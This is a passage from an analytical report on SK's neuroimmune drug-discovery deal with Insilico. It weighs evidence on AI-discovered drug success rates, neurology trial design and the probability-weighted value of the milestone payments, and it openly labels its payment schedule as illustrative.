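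Boehringer Ingelheim's nerandomilast was more successful. Boehringer also went to Phase 3 after a 12-week trial, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. In that trial of 147 patients, lung function stayed roughly stable on the drug. In Phase 3, lung function fell by about 115 mL over a year in patients on the higher dose, compared with 184 mL on placebo. This was enough for the FDA to approve the drug in October 2025, although it slowed the disease without stopping it. A similar outcome for rentosertib would be a success, even though its patients would no longer be gaining lung function.

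When SK signed, Gordon reported that rentosertib was still in Phase 2. Insilico announced the start of Phase 3 on 7 July 2026, and the first patient took the drug on 9 September. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes a trial that treats each of 320 patients for 52 weeks, at 47 centres in China. The main measure is the annual rate of FVC decline.

Insilico skipped the larger Phase 2b study that companies often run to choose a dose (Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*), which saves time but leaves more to establish in Phase 3. Nerandomilast's Phase 3 trial had 1,177 patients and found a difference of about 69 mL, an effect that a trial of 320 could easily miss. All the patients in Insilico's Phase 3 trial will again be in China. A separate Phase 2a trial in the United States, planned for 60 people, was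 still enrolling when the Chinese results came out.

The earlier trial recruited 71 people at 22 sites in nine months. At the same rate per site, the 47 Phase 3 centres would need about 19 months to recruit 320 patients, and the last patient would finish treatment around April 2029. SK will probably have to make most of its early decisions about the neuroimmune compounds before the Phase 3 results are available.

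### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

The usual source for success rates is a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group. They looked at the pipelines of more than 100 AI companies and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind the study's percentages.

| | Successful | Rate | 95% range for the true rate | Historical rate used for comparison |
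|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | About 40% |

The ranges are standard calculations from the counts and assume the drugs were a random sample, which they were not. Even under that assumption, the Phase 2 result is compatible with AI-discovered drugs succeeding much more or much less often than others. Reclassifying one success as a failure would lower the rate to 30%.

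The Phase 1 advantage looks better supported, but its size depends on the comparison. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) cites FDA figures in which about 70% of all drugs pass Phase 1, a rate within the range for the AI group.

These numbers are almost three years old, but a 2026 ProMarket commentary and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* still use them. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, likewise concluded that drugs discovered with AI progress through trials at about the same rate as others.

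In July 2026, the market research company BCC Research gave a much more favourable estimate. It said that AI had doubled clinical success rates and that approval rates for "AI-validated targets" had risen to about 20%. But IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), which repeats the estimate, also reports that the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI as of October. The 20% figure must therefore include drugs that most people would not call AI-discovered, or be based on something other than approvals.

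#### Why Phase 1 and Phase 2 might differ

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and software like Chemistry42 can screen for many of the relevant properties in advance. Phase 2 also tests the choice of target, and a well-designed molecule cannot make up for the wrong target.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises an argument by Bender and colleagues, who are less sure that AI deserves credit even for Phase 1 results. Most AI companies have worked on familiar targets with familiar types of molecule, which are less likely to cause unexpected harm. A fair comparison would be between their drugs and conventional drugs for the same targets.

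Both explanations have similar implications for SK. Insilico may well produce compounds that people tolerate, but its record provides much less evidence about whether a new neuroimmune target is the right one.

#### What counts as AI-discovered

Jayatunga and colleagues used a broad definition that included vaccines, antibodies, old drugs that software had matched to new diseases, and conventional compounds for targets that AI had found. According to IntuitionLabs, 67 of the drugs Jayatunga's team counted were still in development, and only 24 of those involved an AI-discovered target.

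Whether AI has already produced an approved treatment depends on whether the definition includes repurposed drugs. In early 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used its software to propose baricitinib, an arthritis drug that people had designed years earlier, as a treatment for COVID-19. The FDA approved that use in 2022.

Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib may be approved next, which could cause a bigger argument about AI's role in drug design. The FDA should decide on it in the first quarter of 2027. The pill cleared the skin completely in more than 35% of patients after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for an approved rival. Its developers, Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, relied heavily on software that calculates the physics of binding, though many news reports call the drug AI-designed. Because they chose a target that another company's drug had already shown to work, approval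 would be no evidence that AI can choose a target, though it would be good evidence that computers can help improve a molecule.

"Success" in a trial can also mean either that a drug appeared safe or that it moved to the next phase. Historical success rates usually measure how often drugs move to the next phase. The OCD drug DSP-1181 had a good safety profile in Phase 1, but its developers dropped it, so it counts as a failure by that measure.

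The better-known drugs linked to AI have had mixed results:

| Drug | Disease | Main contribution of software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Improving the molecule | Beat an approved drug in Phase 3 |
| Rentosertib | IPF | Choosing the target and designing the molecule | Promising Phase 2a trial; now in Phase 3 |
| REC-4881 | Familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease | Matching an existing compound to the disease | Positive early results in 2025 |
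| REC-994 | Cerebral cavernous malformation | Matching an existing compound to the disease | Limited efficacy in Phase 2 |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Choosing the target | Failed in Phase 2 in 2023 |
| EXS-21546 | Cancer | Designing the molecule | Stopped in 2023, partly because of a competitor's data |
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designing the molecule | Stopped after Phase 1 |

*AI in Drug Discovery* covers several of these failures. The table is too selective to give a success rate, because companies publicise some drugs more than others. Rentosertib is the only drug in the table for which software both chose the target and designed the molecule.

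### Results in brain diseases

No molecule designed with AI appears to have shown a convincing benefit in a brain disease. Several companies have tried, using AI in different ways.

DSP-1181 came closest to the kind of molecule SK wants, because its developers used AI to design it for the brain. It acted on a serotonin receptor (*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*), but its developers stopped work on it before testing whether it helped patients.

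REC-994, an existing compound, got further. The American company Recursion used software to analyse images of cells and picked it out as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels can bleed into the brain. In a Phase 2 trial of 62 people, some patients on the higher dose seemed to have smaller lesions after a year. The improvement did not hold up with longer treatment, and Recursion ended the programme in 2025.

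Another American company, Verge Genomics, took an approach similar to Insilico's ALS research. It used machine learning on tissue from people with ALS to choose the enzyme PIKfyve as a target, then developed a drug to block it. Verge stopped the programme in December 2024 after the drug failed to help patients in an early trial.

Developers found ulotaront, a schizophrenia drug, with software that analysed how mice behaved after taking different compounds. In a four-week trial of 245 people, symptoms improved by 17.2 points on a standard scale with ulotaront and by 9.7 points with placebo. Two larger Phase 3 trials failed in 2023, with unusually strong improvement among people on placebo.

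If repurposed drugs count, one product developed with the help of AI has been approved for a brain condition. BioXcel used AI to help identify the old sedative dexmedetomidine as a treatment for agitation in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. In 2022, the FDA approved it as a film that dissolves in the mouth. But doctors already knew that dexmedetomidine calmed people, so it is a poor precedent for slowing an immune disease of the brain with a new molecule.

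### Success rates in neurology

The most widely used breakdown comes from BIO and two data companies, which followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. BIO is the trade group that runs the convention where SK and Insilico announced their agreement.

| Stage | All diseases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 52.0% | 47.7% |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 28.9% | 26.8% |
| Phase 3 to application for approval | 57.8% | 53.1% |
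| Application to approval | 90.6% | 86.7% |
| **Phase 1 to approval** | **7.9%** | **5.9%** |

Neurological drugs do slightly worse at every stage, and these differences compound. The data end in 2020, so they leave out some later approvals in Alzheimer's disease and ALS. They also combine very different conditions, from migraine to Parkinson's. Autoimmune drugs did better, with 10.7% reaching approval, and may be a fairer comparison if SK's targets are in the blood.

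*Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* cites FDA figures for all drugs that put success at about 33% in Phase 2 and 25% to 30% in Phase 3, for an overall rate of 6% to 7%. Other sources differ on the phases in which drugs fail but also put the overall failure rate at 90% or more.

#### Slow diseases and variable patients

A common approximation for the size of a trial shows why neurology is difficult:

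patients per group ≈ 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

Here *d* is the average difference the drug makes, and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Suppose people with a disease lose an average of 10 points a year on a disability scale, with a standard deviation of 10. A drug that slows the loss by 30% makes a difference of 3 points after a year, so a trial needs about 180 people per group. If the drug's target matters in only half the patients, the average difference falls to 1.5 points, and the trial needs about 710 people per group. A company that runs the smaller trial will probably conclude that the drug doesn't work, even though it helps half the people who take it.

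Shortening the trial to six months has a similar effect, because patients have lost only about 5 points by then and there is less decline for the drug to prevent. If their scores vary as much as before, the company again needs about 710 patients per group.

Treatment can also hide the disease. Levodopa relieves many symptoms of Parkinson's, so a patient's score may depend on when they last took it. To test whether a drug slows the disease, researchers therefore often recruit newly diagnosed people who don't yet need levodopa, but these patients are harder to find.

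Neurologists also lack an early measure as simple as the lung function test in the rentosertib trial. The best recent advance is measuring neurofilament in the blood. The FDA gave the ALS drug tofersen accelerated approval in 2023 largely because it lowered neurofilament, even though the main trial had not shown a clear benefit to patients. But neurofilament rises with many kinds of nerve damage, so it may not show whether a drug has acted on the intended immune pathway.

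### From counting seizures to slowing a disease

SK learned to run trials in epilepsy, one of the easier areas of neurology in which to test drugs. Patients or their families can count seizures in a diary. An effective drug usually starts to reduce them within weeks, and researchers can compare each person's seizures before and after treatment.

One of cenobamate's main trials enrolled 437 adults who still had seizures while taking other drugs. They kept seizure diaries for eight weeks, then added cenobamate or a placebo for 18 weeks. Seizures fell by a median of 55% on the middle dose and 24% on placebo. A company can get an earlier sign of efficacy from people whose brain waves react to flashing lights. SK tested single doses of cenobamate in a few such patients.

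The neuroimmune trials would look quite different:

| Disease | Usual main measure | Usual treatment period in the main trials |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | Seizures recorded in a diary | 3 to 4 months |
| Relapsing MS | Relapses | About 2 years |
| Progressive MS | Lasting worsening of disability | 2 to 3 years or more |
| Neuromyelitis optica | Time to the next relapse | Months to years, depending on relapses |
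| ALS | Loss of physical function, and survival | 6 months to a year |
| Parkinson's disease, to slow it | Score on a movement scale | A year or more |

Many people with MS go a year or more without a relapse, so a patient's recent history doesn't reliably predict the next few months, and the company has to compare large groups. It also usually has to test its drug against an effective treatment, because leaving people with active MS on a placebo for two years would put them at risk of permanent disability. Epilepsy trials avoid most of this problem by adding the new drug to whatever patients already take.

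Disability trials also depend more on the examiner. A neurologist scores how well the patient walks, sees and uses their hands, then repeats the examination three or six months later to check that any decline has lasted. SK would need to train examiners at many hospitals to score consistently, and keep patients in the trial for years. Patients who drop out may be getting worse, which can make a drug look better than it is.

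Some of what SK learned about managing a rare and dangerous side effect of cenobamate would carry over to the neuroimmune field, where BTK inhibitors have damaged patients' livers. In early cenobamate studies, three people developed DRESS, a severe allergic reaction, and one died. SK started later patients on a low dose, raised it every two weeks, and found no cases among 1,339 people in a large safety study.

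SK has less experience in choosing which patients to study and deciding whether an ambiguous Phase 2 result justifies a Phase 3 trial. Those decisions matter more here than in epilepsy, where trials usually show within months if a drug has no effect on seizures. SK could reduce the risk by starting with relapsing MS or an antibody disease, where brain scans or relapses show fairly clearly whether a drug works, before trying to slow Parkinson's.

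### The odds for three programmes

If each programme has a probability *p* of success, and the programmes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)³

At the neurology rate of 5.9% from Phase 1, this gives 1 − 0.941³, or about 17%.

SK's programmes have not reached Phase 1, however. In the 2010 Eli Lilly model that allowed 4.5 years for early research, an estimated 80% of programmes find a hit, 75% of those find a lead, 85% of those produce a preclinical candidate, and 69% of candidates pass the safety studies. This leaves 35% of the original programmes. The chance of approval from the start of research is therefore about 2.1% per target, and the chance of at least one approval from three targets is about 6%.

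Insilico would argue that it does better than Lilly's averages. An optimistic case might assume that all three targets produce a drug that reaches Phase 1, that these drugs pass Phase 1 at the 87.5% rate in Jayatunga's count, and that they pass later stages at the usual rates for neurology drugs.

| Assumptions | Chance per target | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology average, starting at Phase 1 | 5.9% | 17% |
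| Neurology average, with ordinary preclinical losses | 2.1% | 6% |
| Autoimmune average, with ordinary preclinical losses | 3.8% | 11% |
| Optimistic case for Insilico | 10.8% | 29% |

Even in the optimistic case, the chance that all three programmes fail is about 71%. The averages include many drugs for established targets, so they may overstate the odds of success if SK has chosen very new ones. But a compound that fails in one disease might work in another, as Hwang hopes, which would give each target more than one chance.

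#### If the programmes are not independent

The three programmes share Insilico's software and chemists, SK's management and perhaps some biology. If PandaOmics gives too much weight to signals from dying tissue, for example, the partners could be wrong about all three targets.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that their approach suits neuroimmune disease, and that each drug that reaches Phase 1 has a 29.5% chance of approval if it does and no chance otherwise. Each drug's overall chance of approval is still 5.9%, but the chance that at least one of the three is approved falls from 17% to 13%. If the three drugs always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 5.9%.

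The chance that all three drugs succeed rises from about 1 in 4,900 to about 1 in 200, while the expected number of approved drugs stays at 0.18. Shared risk therefore makes it more likely that the drugs all succeed or all fail, but it does not change the average amount Insilico would receive if each drug has its own payments.

#### The milestone money

The payment schedule below is invented, apart from the upfront payment and the near-term total. It divides the money equally among the targets and puts about 83% of it in sales milestones, as in SK's agreement with 1ST. Approved drugs are assumed to earn a quarter of their sales milestones on average. The calculation uses the neurology rates with ordinary preclinical losses.

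| Event | Payment per target | Chance of reaching it | Expected payment for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $1.5 million | 100% | $4.5 million |
| Preclinical candidate | $4.5 million | 51% | $6.9 million |
| Start of Phase 2 | $10 million | 16.8% | $5.0 million |
| Start of Phase 3 | $30 million | 4.5% | $4.0 million |
| Approval | $100 million | 2.1% | $6.2 million |
| Sales milestones | Up to $711.5 million | 2.1%, then a quarter of the money | $11.1 million |
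| **Total** | | | **$37.7 million** |

That is about 1.5% of the $2.5725 billion headline value, before royalties. Discounting the later payments at 10% a year would reduce the expected total to roughly $20 million. In the optimistic case, the expected total is about $155 million before discounting, or 6% of the headline value.

The most likely outcomes are well below even these averages, because a small chance of a very large payment raises the average. At ordinary failure rates, there is an 87% chance that none of the three drugs starts Phase 3. In that case, Insilico would receive at most $48 million under this schedule, and only if all three reached Phase 2.

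If SK's drugs passed Phase 2 at the 40% rate in Jayatunga's count instead of neurology's 26.8%, the expected total would rise from about $38 million to $48 million, which is still too little to make the headline value realistic.
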